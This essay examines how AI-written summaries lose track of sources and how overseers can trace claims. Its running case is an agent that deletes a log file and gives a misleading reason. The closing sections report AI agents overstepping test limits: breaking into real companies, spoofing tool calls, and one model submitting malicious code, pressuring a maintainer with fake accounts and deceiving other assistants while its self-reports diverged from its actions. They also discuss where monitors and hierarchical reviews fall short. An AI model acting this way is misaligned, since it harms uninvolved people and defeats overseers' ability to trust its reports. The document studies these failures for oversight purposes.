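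To make training examples, GPT-4o proposed labels for existing answers, and human experts corrected or discarded them. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate 12,540 of these examples. It then practiced on 5,256 more. For each question it wrote several answers, software scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was

reward = α × text similarity + β × provenance F1

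Text similarity measures how closely the answer matches a reference answer, and α and β set the weight of each part. F1 combines the precision and recall of the model's labels in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label counts as correct only if all three parts match. Suppose the model wrote "quotation" instead of "inference" for item 2. Only one of its two labels would be correct, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5, even though the model found both sources.

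GenProve reached an F1 of 51%, compared with 45% for the best of 14 other models and 33% for Qwen3-8B before training. Imitation alone had already brought F1 to 50%, and the practice stage mainly raised the overall quality of the answers, as judged by another model. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only provenance, F1 rose to 60%, but the answers matched the references much less closely.

The comparison favors GenProve because it was trained on labels from the same collection, while the other models had only instructions. GPT-5 scored just 18%, perhaps partly because it applied different definitions of compression and inference. Models also lose points for citing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well.

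Quotations were much easier for models to label than inferences. This is a problem for overseers, who most need to know where the summarizer drew its own conclusions. In one case from Wei and colleagues, the model cited relevant evidence but gave the wrong relation.

A correct relation label shows how the summarizer used a source, but not where the source got its information. If the summary says "The monitoring model classed the deletion as routine cleanup", the correct label is "quotation", which doesn't show that the monitoring model's note was an inference from the agent's statement. If the monitoring model had also labeled its note, the overseer could trace the claim from the summary to the note and then to item 2. This works only if everyone in the chain, including the engineer, adds labels.

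### Finding the sources afterwards

Many organizations use a company's model that they can't retrain, and may have a summarizer they don't want to replace, but they can still add provenance to the finished text. Guan tested this with a version of CAMS that differed only in looking for sources after writing. Its citation precision was nearly as good, at 79% compared with 84%. However, 11% of its sentences had no citation, and it cited fewer excerpts per claim because it tended to pick only the best match.

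Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test for provenance of this kind. They work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force from about 1.5 million pages of records, and who often read a whole file to check one answer from a model. Let L(T, Q) be the model's answer to question Q when it has the full text T. A passage P passes the test if

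L(P, Q) = L(T, Q)

The model must give the same answer when it has only the passage, though the wording can differ.

Lin and colleagues asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, then asked the question again with only those sentences. On average, the listed sentences failed this test 26% of the time for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Gemini 2 Flash. Lin and colleagues describe the failure rate as roughly half, which fits only Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old, and current ones may do better.

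Their own system, BLIP, searches for a short passage that passes:

1. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model repeats its original answer. If this takes too long, it switches to a faster search.
3. It deletes sentences from these blocks whenever the answer stays the same without them, and stops when removing any one sentence would change the answer.

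The passage always reproduces the answer because BLIP checks this at every step. On five collections of questions, the average passage was 3% to 11% of the text, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. On questions about tables, where the correct rows were known, BLIP found exactly those rows 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 79% for GPT-4o. Eight people who tried BLIP gave its passages an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness.

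But a passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper came out, where an entry in the paper's reference list for a different work from the same year leads to the same answer. If the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone would reproduce it. If the original answer was wrong, BLIP finds a passage that reproduces the mistake. A model that learned the answer in training might also repeat it whatever passage it gets.

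Deleting everything unnecessary can also delete the source information. Suppose the overseer asks why the agent deleted the log file, and the model answers "routine cleanup". The monitoring note reads "Input: agent's statement only. Result: routine cleanup." The result alone is enough to reproduce the answer, so BLIP would delete the sentence about the input, along with the disk record. A participant in the user study had a milder version of this problem when a passage named an officer but left it unclear whether the officer had used force.

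It might help if the overseer instead asked, "Who says the deletion was routine cleanup, and what did they base it on?" A correct answer depends on the note's first sentence, so BLIP should keep that sentence.

### Recording which source depends on which

When a database answers a question by combining rows from several tables, users may need to know which answers to discard if a row turns out to be wrong. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) explains that a list of the rows behind each answer isn't enough. Suppose two answers both have rows r and s on their lists, but the database can also get the first from r alone and the second from s alone. If s is wrong, only the first answer survives, even though the lists are identical. Similarly, a citation such as "(items 2 and 3)" doesn't show whether a claim would survive if one of the items were wrong.

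Green and colleagues give each answer a formula, called a provenance polynomial, in which each source has a letter. Multiplication means the answer needs the sources together, and addition means either source is sufficient alone.

In an example from *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017), a zoologist combines notes from two others, Sue and Val. Sue's notes record that cats eat mice (p) and rats (q). Val's notes record that there are gray mice (r), red mice (s) and gray rats (t). The zoologist concludes that cats eat gray animals, with provenance p·r + q·t, and red animals, with provenance p·s. If Val's notes on mice turn out to be wrong, r and s become 0. The conclusion about gray animals is still supported by q·t, but the provenance for red animals becomes 0, so that conclusion is no longer supported.

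In the log-file case, let a be the agent's statement, m the monitoring model's note and e the engineer's message. The note needs the agent's statement, and the message needs both. If "freeing disk space" and "routine cleanup" count as the same claim, its provenance is

a + a·m + a·m·e

Tannen also describes an absorption rule, a + a·b = a. If a is enough alone, an alternative that needs both a and something else adds nothing. Applying the rule twice reduces the formula to a. If the overseer rejects the agent's statement, a becomes 0 and nothing supports the claim. A summary that treats the three items as separate sources in effect uses a + m + e, which still leaves m + e when a becomes 0.

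The same formula can answer several questions, depending on what the letters and symbols stand for. Tannen's examples include trust, secrecy, confidence and the number of ways to reach an answer. Here they are for the log-file case, with invented values:

| Question | How to read · and + | Values | a + a·m + a·m·e | a + m + e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does trusted evidence support the claim? | "and", "or" | a = no; m, e = yes | No | Yes |
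| How much confidence does it deserve? | Multiply, take the largest | a = 0.3; m, e = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Who may see it? | Take the strictest level, take the least strict | a = secret; m, e = public | Secret | Public |
| How many ways lead to it? | Multiply, add | All = 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, "several sources" can look reasonable because there are three ways to reach the claim. But the count doesn't show whether all three depend on the same statement. The absorption rule doesn't apply to counting, so a system should keep the full formula and reduce it only for the other questions. The full formula is also useful to someone investigating the monitoring.

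If the monitoring model had checked a cleanup schedule (s) instead of relying on the agent, the formula would be a + s·m + s·m·e. The claim would then still be supported without the agent's statement.

The method's confidence score takes the best alternative, so two independent sources at 0.7 still give 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule would let them strengthen each other. The method also has no good way to represent evidence against a claim. Tannen noted in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information, so the disk record needs a separate entry for such evidence. The most important limit is that a summarizer with a folder of messages has to work out who relied on whom, while a database can record which rows it combines.

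### A record for each claim

Each of these methods keeps something that the others lose. The record below is a synthesis of them with the older practices of intelligence services and historians, not a tested standard. The author, access and reliability fields come from intelligence source descriptors, and the exact passage comes from CAMS. The "derived from" field does the job of a hadith's chain of names or a provenance polynomial. Reader access reflects the rule that courts apply to summaries of large files. The middle column is filled in for the monitoring model's claim that the deletion was routine cleanup:

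| Field | Entry | How the summarizer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Monitoring model; no known interest in the outcome | Copy the name from metadata; judge the interest |
| Source access | Inferred from the agent's statement; did not check the disk | Copy from a log of what the monitoring model received; otherwise judge |
| Reliability | Usually right in earlier cases, when it had evidence to examine | Copy from a track record; otherwise write "not known" |
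| Derived from | Item 2 | Copy from the same log; otherwise judge by comparing texts |
| Exact passage | "Input: agent's statement only. Result: routine cleanup." | Copy, then check with software |
| Reader access | The overseer can open items 2 and 3 | Copy from file permissions |

Metadata is information that a computer system stores about a file, such as who created it and when. Copying metadata is much safer than asking a model to guess it, but somebody has to save it first. In the log-file case, the most useful step would be to log every document the monitoring model receives. The log would show that the note depends on item 2, so no model would have to infer it.

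People rarely leave such a log. If the engineer forwarded the monitoring note, the email system will have a record of it. If the engineer retyped it, the summarizer can only compare the wording and the times, and should write "appears to repeat item 3" instead of "derived from item 3". The overseer can then tell which entries are based on a machine's records and which on a model's judgment.

With a record for each of the five items, the summarizer could replace "Several sources indicate routine cleanup" with this:

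> The only first-hand source for "routine cleanup" is the agent's statement that it was freeing disk space (item 2). A monitoring model given only this statement called the deletion routine cleanup (item 3), and an engineer repeated the model's description (item 4). A disk record shows ample free space at the time (item 5). The operating system's record confirms the deletion but not the reason (item 1). Nobody has checked this agent's earlier explanations.

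The sentence about the disk record doesn't come from any field in the monitoring model's record. Each record describes the source of one claim, so the summarizer still has to compare the claims and report evidence against them.

### What keeping the sources costs

The new summary has about 75 words instead of five. In a file with hundreds of claims, a summary this detailed might be too long to be useful. But a 16-word summary can keep the cues that matter most: "Only the agent's own statement supports routine cleanup, and a disk record shows ample free space." It can also link to the full records. However, the summarizer can misjudge which cues would change the reader's mind.

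CAMS also adds about 65 seconds of computer time per summary, but it saves a reader 22 seconds for each claim they check. Guan calculates that it saves time overall once somebody checks three claims, if a second of computer time is valued as highly as a second of a reader's time. The extra computer time brings very little benefit when people only skim the summary.

Some sources must stay confidential. With a record of sources, a summary can hide the author's name and still report how the sources are related, for example "Sources 2 and 3 rely on Source 1," so the reader knows there is only one observation. In a small organization this might be enough to identify the person, so somebody has to decide case by case. Summaries that lose track of sources also risk releasing secrets (see the secrecy row in the table of formulas). A public note that repeats a secret statement should be secret, but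 a system that treats the note as a separate source would release it.

Numbers in a record can look more exact than they are. If somebody guesses a confidence of 0.9 for one source and 0.8 for another, the formula for joint use multiplies them to give 0.72, which looks like a measurement. "Right in 18 of 20 earlier cases" is better than "0.9" because the reader can see how much evidence there is and ask whether those cases resembled this one. When nobody has kept a tally, writing "not known" is more honest than giving any number.

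Wrong entries may be the most serious problem. Suppose a model fills in each field correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated. Only 74% of records would have all six fields right, and a file of five records would contain 1.5 errors on average. Some errors matter more than others, such as those about whether a message is independent evidence. If the engineer had checked the disk, recording the message as a copy would discard an independent observation. If the engineer hadn't, recording it as independent would count the agent's statement twice. A wrong entry can also do more harm than a blank one, because a reader who sees "derived from: none" has no reason to investigate.

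Finally, sources can exaggerate their own standing. An agent might write, "I confirmed with the security team that this log was no longer needed." A summarizer that fills in the record from the text could then list the security team as a second source. Software that checks the exact passage wouldn't catch this, because the words are in the file. In earlier tests by Pradhan and Goley, models gave considerable weight to claims that only sounded methodical, which suggests that the risk is real. The safest rule is to take authorship and access information from records that the source cannot edit, and to report anything a source says about itself as a claim: "The agent says the security team agreed; the file contains no message from the security team."

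## What people do with source information in AI summaries

The longer summary of the log-file case names every source and explains how the sources are related. This helps only if the overseer notices the information and gives it the right weight. Intelligence officers interpreted the same Admiralty grade in very different ways, so overseers may misread even careful labels.

### Counting repeated reports

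*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people account for a shared source when several reports agree. Some sets of reports relied on different primary sources (a true consensus), and others relied on a single one (a false consensus). Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both, even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable. An overseer could also know that copies add no evidence and still find three items more reassuring than one.

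Readers who are equally confident in a claim whether its reports are independent or copied can be making two different mistakes. In the earlier calculation for the log-file case, routine cleanup had a probability of 0.87 with three independent reports and 0.43 with one report and two copies. A reader who estimates 0.65 in both cases trusts the copies too much and the independent reports too little.

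Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suggested that people are often unsure whether primary sources are independent. This doubt is reasonable, since four experts may all have used the same data. The illusion of consensus appeared when the experiments left the sources' independence unclear. Participants were better at telling a true consensus from a false one when the experiments emphasized that the sources had separate data.

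A summarizer should therefore state when a source reached a conclusion independently as plainly as it states when a source copied one. If the engineer in the log-file case had examined the disk, "An engineer agreed" would omit that check. "An engineer checked the disk separately and reached the same conclusion" would give the overseer a reason to count the agreement as additional evidence.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research which found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable. Explaining the labeling policy did not remove this effect. If a summary notes that the monitoring model relied on the agent's statement but adds no note to the engineer's message, the message may look more independent than it would have with no labels. Labeling the message, for example, as "basis not known"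 would avoid giving that impression.

### Citations, trust and checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had people ask a chatbot questions. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

A citation can make readers trust an answer more even if they never open it. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already had doubts.

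Sources can still improve judgment. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong. Verifiable sources made people rely less on the wrong answers and supported reliance on the right ones.

In ordinary web searches, people rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google doesn't show summaries for every kind of question.

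These were mostly people looking things up for themselves. Someone with a case to decide has more reason to check sources, but there is little evidence on professional searches. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) gave 30 people a search engine for social science with and without AI summaries. They clicked slightly fewer results when summaries were available, but the study was too small to support a firm conclusion.

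Readers who skip the sources may also learn less. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports on seven experiments in which more than 10,000 participants learned about topics such as gardening and health from a chatbot's summary or a web search. Those who used the summaries learned faster but could give fewer concrete facts afterwards. An unsigned *Research Summary* of what appears to be the same work reports that the pattern held when the chatbot's summaries included real web links. It attributes the difference to the model finding, comparing and combining sources for the reader.

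In the log-file case, comparing the monitoring note with the engineer's message is the work that would expose the copying.

### Influence that readers don't notice

Readers can follow a summary even when they distrust it. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants made decisions using AI summaries and user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

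A warning that AI makes mistakes may not help these readers much, because they are already skeptical. *First Impressions* suggests prompting them to think about how the summary has affected their decision. An overseer could do something similar by writing down a provisional judgment based on the original items before reading the summary, at least in a small case.

One-sided summaries shift readers' opinions modestly. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary emphasizing benefits, one emphasizing harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

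Overall, summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. When the researchers analyzed summaries about harms and benefits separately, this difference was clear only for those about harms. People less familiar with a topic were generally easier to persuade with a summary about benefits.

Overseers often read the summary first, and they usually need it most when they don't know the subject. An overseer who has just read "Several sources indicate routine cleanup" may dismiss the disk record as an oddity, much as the analysts who believed Curveball explained away the wall in the satellite images.

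### Three interfaces for checking

Several research groups have tried to make checking easier by changing how sources appear on screen. Three studies from 2026 reached quite different results.

PaperTrail splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into individual claims, then shows which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer omits.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and one defending a paper against criticism. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, ordinary citations that opened the relevant source text. These were the averages:

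| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

Participants using PaperTrail became more suspicious of the model but did not edit its text any more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface may have distracted them from editing. Alternatively, PaperTrail may have reassured some people and worried others, so that the effects canceled out.

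The measure of reliance also has limits. It is

reliance = 1 − (word changes / words in the longer version)

The study calculated reliance as one minus the share of words an editor changed, leaving out minor words such as "the". If an editor changes "Disk records support routine cleanup" to "Disk records contradict routine cleanup", one word in five has changed, so reliance is 0.8. That is higher than the study's average, even though the edit reverses the meaning. The study did not measure whether the edited texts were more accurate, so PaperTrail could have led people to make better corrections without making more of them.

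However, the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they rushed through without using the interface's features. A busy overseer might do the same, so the excluded people could be informative too.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that underlined quotations in an AI's answers in green if the words closely matched the source document, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right place. Twenty-six creative professionals had 20 minutes to develop climate stories with this version and another 20 with plain quotations. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source.

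| Average per person | Plain quotations | Colored quotations | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they hovered over a citation or underline | 3.5 | 21.4 | Yes |
| Times they opened a source | 1.8 | 2.6 | No |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |

The sixfold increase in hovering came from the underlines added in the colored version, which received 525 of its 555 hovers. The numbered citations, which showed the source's organization, document type and year, received 30, compared with about 90 in the plain version. The colors seem to have drawn attention to whether a quotation was exact and away from who had written the document.

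Color-coding quotations by confidence helped people find suspicious ones. Participants hovered over low-confidence quotations more often than high-confidence ones, and the researchers found that 79 of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red were wrong. Seventeen people opened at least one source with the colors, compared with 11 without them, but a third opened none even with the colors. The study did not measure whether the colors made the stories more accurate.

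A green underline shows only that the words are in the document, so "routine cleanup" would be underlined in green whether it came from the monitoring note or the engineer's message. One participant trusted the system more after seeing a confidence score of 100%. An overseer who reacted the same way would trust the agent's explanation more because somebody had copied it accurately.

Only the third study found that people judged summaries more accurately. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a tool that spreads the source documents over a canvas beside the summary and draws lines from each claim to its evidence. They compared two canvas layouts with an ordinary list. All three versions had the same evidence links, so the study tested the effect of the layout, not of having sources. Both canvas layouts improved overall accuracy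 and reduced workload, most clearly when people had to work out which documents were relevant.

The more successful layout puts a document closer to the summary if it has a strong match with any sentence there. Its height on the canvas depends on which sentences it matches:

position = Σ j · w(j) / Σ w(j)

Here j is the number of a summary sentence and w(j) is the document's highest match score with that sentence. A document that matches sentence 1 at 0.8 and sentence 3 at 0.2 has a position of (1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 1.0 = 1.4, so it appears near the first sentence.

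This arrangement depends on the summary, so it can't reliably show what the summary left out. A row of disk figures that resembles none of the summary's sentences would end up far from them. The second layout places documents near others on the same subject and then adds the summary sentences, so a group of documents with no sentence nearby is a visible sign of an omission. In an example from the paper, this exposes a cluster on dark matter and advanced jet engines that the summary hardly covers.

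Neither layout shows that one document copied another.

### When the reviewer's memory changes

Many organizations rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. Often that person attended the meeting or saw the incident, and checks the summary against their memory. This works only if reading the summary doesn't change what they remember.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed participants a short animated video in which a red car hit a pedestrian at an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test.

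*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an analysis of 328 people who had watched a video. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants had not simply forgotten the video, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it was day or night.

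The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference, nor did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. Labeling the summary as AI-written would therefore not have protected them.

Human review is a weaker safeguard if an error in the summary can change the reviewer's memory of the event, because the reviewer relies on that memory to find the error. The reviewer may approve the summary in good faith. A second reviewer who saw the same event and read the same summary may make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

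The experiment is limited because the researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, and it was a minor, believable detail. People might more easily catch a summary that got the main event wrong. The same team had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 of them failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment did not test how an omission that large affects memory.

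The timing may also have strengthened the effect, because participants in the new study received the misleading information just before the test. SmarterArticles notes that in a series of experiments from the 1970s, misleading information did more harm just before a test than right after the event. A witness who rereads a summary on the way into court is in much the same position.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found a weaker effect in another study, which compared misleading summaries with chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the chatbots produced the most false memories. People who read misleading summaries had slightly more false memories than those who received accurate information, but the difference could have been due to chance. Misleading summaries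 may therefore distort some memories much more than others.

The safest response is to compare the summary with the record rather than with memory. An overseer who opens the disk record can see how much space there was, even if the summary led them to believe otherwise. If no record exists, reviewers can write down what they remember before they read the summary.

### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but fewer than half of the officials who tested it said it gave them the correct information, and 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

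When a summary's references work, an official can use them to find the original passage and correct any mistake. Without references, the official can confirm even a correct summary only by searching the transcript, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

If the references work, officials should have time to check a summary's statements. If each statement took 31 seconds, as in Guan's test of citations to whole passages, an official could check 20 in about ten minutes and still save 13 minutes on the case. Asylum transcripts may well take longer to check, and checking statements this way would not reveal anything the summary left out.

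Omissions and small changes in wording matter a great deal in asylum cases, because claims often depend on the claimant's own account and officials look for contradictions in it. Suppose a claimant says, "My neighbor told me the police had come to the house," and the summary reads, "Police came to the claimant's house." The summary presents hearsay as fact, which makes the claim look stronger. But if the claimant later explains that they weren't at home, an official who has read only the summary may think the story has changed and find the claimant less credible because of the summarizer's error.

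Many claimants also speak through an interpreter, so the transcript records the interpreter's version of what they said. A link to the transcript lets the official check the summary, but not the accuracy of the interpretation.

The time savings and the officials' opinions also don't show whether the summaries led to better or worse decisions. The Home Office could find out by having officials decide the same cases with and without summaries and comparing their decisions and reasons.

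### Police reports

A police officer who checks an AI-drafted report also becomes its official author. Axon, a major American supplier of body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs it as their own account.

The signed report can contain sentences written by both the officer and the model. The officer may have kept the model's sentences because they were right or because the error was easy to miss. The final text doesn't show who wrote a sentence or why the officer kept it.

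Software that police were testing in Heber City, Utah, picked up a Disney film playing in the background and produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog. An officer would never sign a report with such an obvious error, but might well sign one that named the wrong person as the first to shout.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft, which would show which words the model had written. It also reported that an Axon manager had described this as a deliberate choice to spare customers trouble over disclosure. Without the draft, a defense lawyer who asks whether the officer wrote a particular phrase has to rely on the officer's memory.

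California has since passed a law on this, Senate Bill 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy under which:

- a report written with AI discloses this and names the program
- the officer signs to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- the agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report
- an audit trail identifies who used the AI and which video or audio recordings went into the report

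Under the law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once claimed. A 2025 Utah law also requires a disclosure and a confirmation that the officer has checked the report for accuracy, but California's rules on drafts and recordings give outsiders much more to check.

Even with a saved draft, some questions about authorship remain. Suppose an officer shouts, "Keep your hands away from your waistband!" on a recording, the model's draft says, "The man reached for his waistband," and the officer signs the report with that sentence unchanged. Comparing the draft with the report shows that the model wrote the sentence and the officer kept it, but not whether the officer saw the man reach or the model inferred the movement from the shout.

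Asking the officer may not settle it either, because after reading the draft they may sincerely remember a movement they never saw. If they then testify to it in court, their testimony will agree with the report, but both may come from the model's guess. This would be circular reporting, and the officer's signature and testimony would make it very hard to detect.

The video might show what the man did, if the camera was pointing at him. Otherwise, the best protection would be for officers to dictate a short account of what they saw before they open the draft. The agency could keep this account with the first draft and the recording. An account that mentions the movement gives the sentence a firsthand source, but if the officer mentions the movement only after reading the draft, the court has reason to ask where it came from.

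## When the evidence is about an AI system

A police officer can write down what they saw before a model drafts the report, but when an AI system's own conduct is in question, often nobody was watching. Much of the evidence then comes from the system itself, from other models made by the same company, or from the company, which has a stake in the outcome.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind of item | Who wrote it | What the author had access to | What it depends on |
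|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | Logging software | The commands, file changes or network traffic it was set up to log | Whether the model could edit it |
| The model's account | The model under investigation | Its instructions and earlier output, but perhaps not the causes of its behavior | The question it was answering |
| Another model's assessment | A second model, often from the same company | A transcript, or part of one | The records and, often, the first model's account |
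| A company's report | Company staff, sometimes with help from its models | Internal material that readers may never see | All of the above |

In the log-file case, items 1 and 5 are records, item 2 is the agent's account, and item 3 is another model's assessment. If the agent's developer then announced that its review had found routine cleanup, that announcement would be a company report and might rest on item 3 alone.

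It isn't always obvious which kind an item is. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a newsletter, describes an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt and colleagues, from the research groups Redwood Research and METR, reviewed roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, at least 96 of which contained successful "tool-call spoofing". A tool call is the text a model writes to ask its software to run something, so a reader could mistake a fake one for a record of an action. A log kept by the computer that runs the commands is safer evidence.

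Records can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask a model about. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this led to the discovery that some of the agents had acted against real people and organizations.

### Layered summaries for human reviewers

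Companies have too many transcripts to read, so they summarize them in layers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this after it launched a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Anthropic wanted to catch users who misused the feature, but the same method could be used to review an agent's conduct.

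1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers the user's intent and any real-world outcomes.
2. A model receives hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes an overview of what the user is doing and what harm it might cause. It cites representative interactions.
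3. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review.
4. A reviewer reads the overview. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The second layer can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button is harmless, but thousands of such requests may amount to a click farm, which defrauds advertisers.

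Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries from the first layer with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding about harm. These figures include summaries rated "mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor faults. At the same rate, about 12 of the summaries in an overview built from 300 would not be accurate enough.

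Sumers and colleagues found the overviews reliable in practice but harder to score, because they contain broader inferences. The random sample is a good safeguard, since the model that wrote the overview also chose its citations. But a small sample can miss rare events. If 6 of a user's 300 interactions were harmful and the overview cited none of them, a random sample of 20 would have about a one-in-three chance of including any. Reviewers following this procedure also draw the sample only after finding the overview suspicious. To find out what the overviews miss, they would also have to read some of the original interactions behind overviews that look harmless.

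If a fixed summary form has a field for the user's intent, the model will fill it in, whether the user stated an intent or the model had to guess. A form for summarizing an agent's transcript should at least have separate fields for what the agent did and what it said it was doing.

### Investigations by related models

A model can also search the transcripts itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic had found these incidents with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across those transcripts while assembling files for METR.

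Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but the sample is small. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

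Anthropic found that the Claude models in the four incidents tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. A Claude reviewer might misread the same evidence, much as Bloch's three scales agreed on the wrong weight because they shared a defect. Claude did recognize the known incidents, which counts against this worry but doesn't rule it out.

The agents that did the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight*, the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An overseer who had read only the agents' first conclusions couldn't have known that data was missing.

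A related model can still be useful as an investigator, since people could not read 9.2 million transcripts. But the claim "we found no other incidents" should come with a description of who searched, what they searched and how many planted or known cases the search caught.

### What a model says about its own conduct

AISI's July incident led to the most detailed test so far of whether a model's answers about its conduct match what it does. In an exercise, AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

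In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation for AISI without internet access. Their method relied on a compaction summary, which an agent uses in place of its earlier work when a transcript grows too long. The experiment went like this:

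1. The researchers stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code and produced a compaction summary.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. In some runs, Mythos 5 continued the task from this summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results.
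4. In others, it answered direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Under these conditions, the model's answer did not help predict whether the model would attack, because its likelihood ratio was about 1. As the information accumulated, Mythos 5 became much more likely to call the attack harmful but no less likely to carry it out. The answer was still good evidence that the model could recognize the harm when asked.

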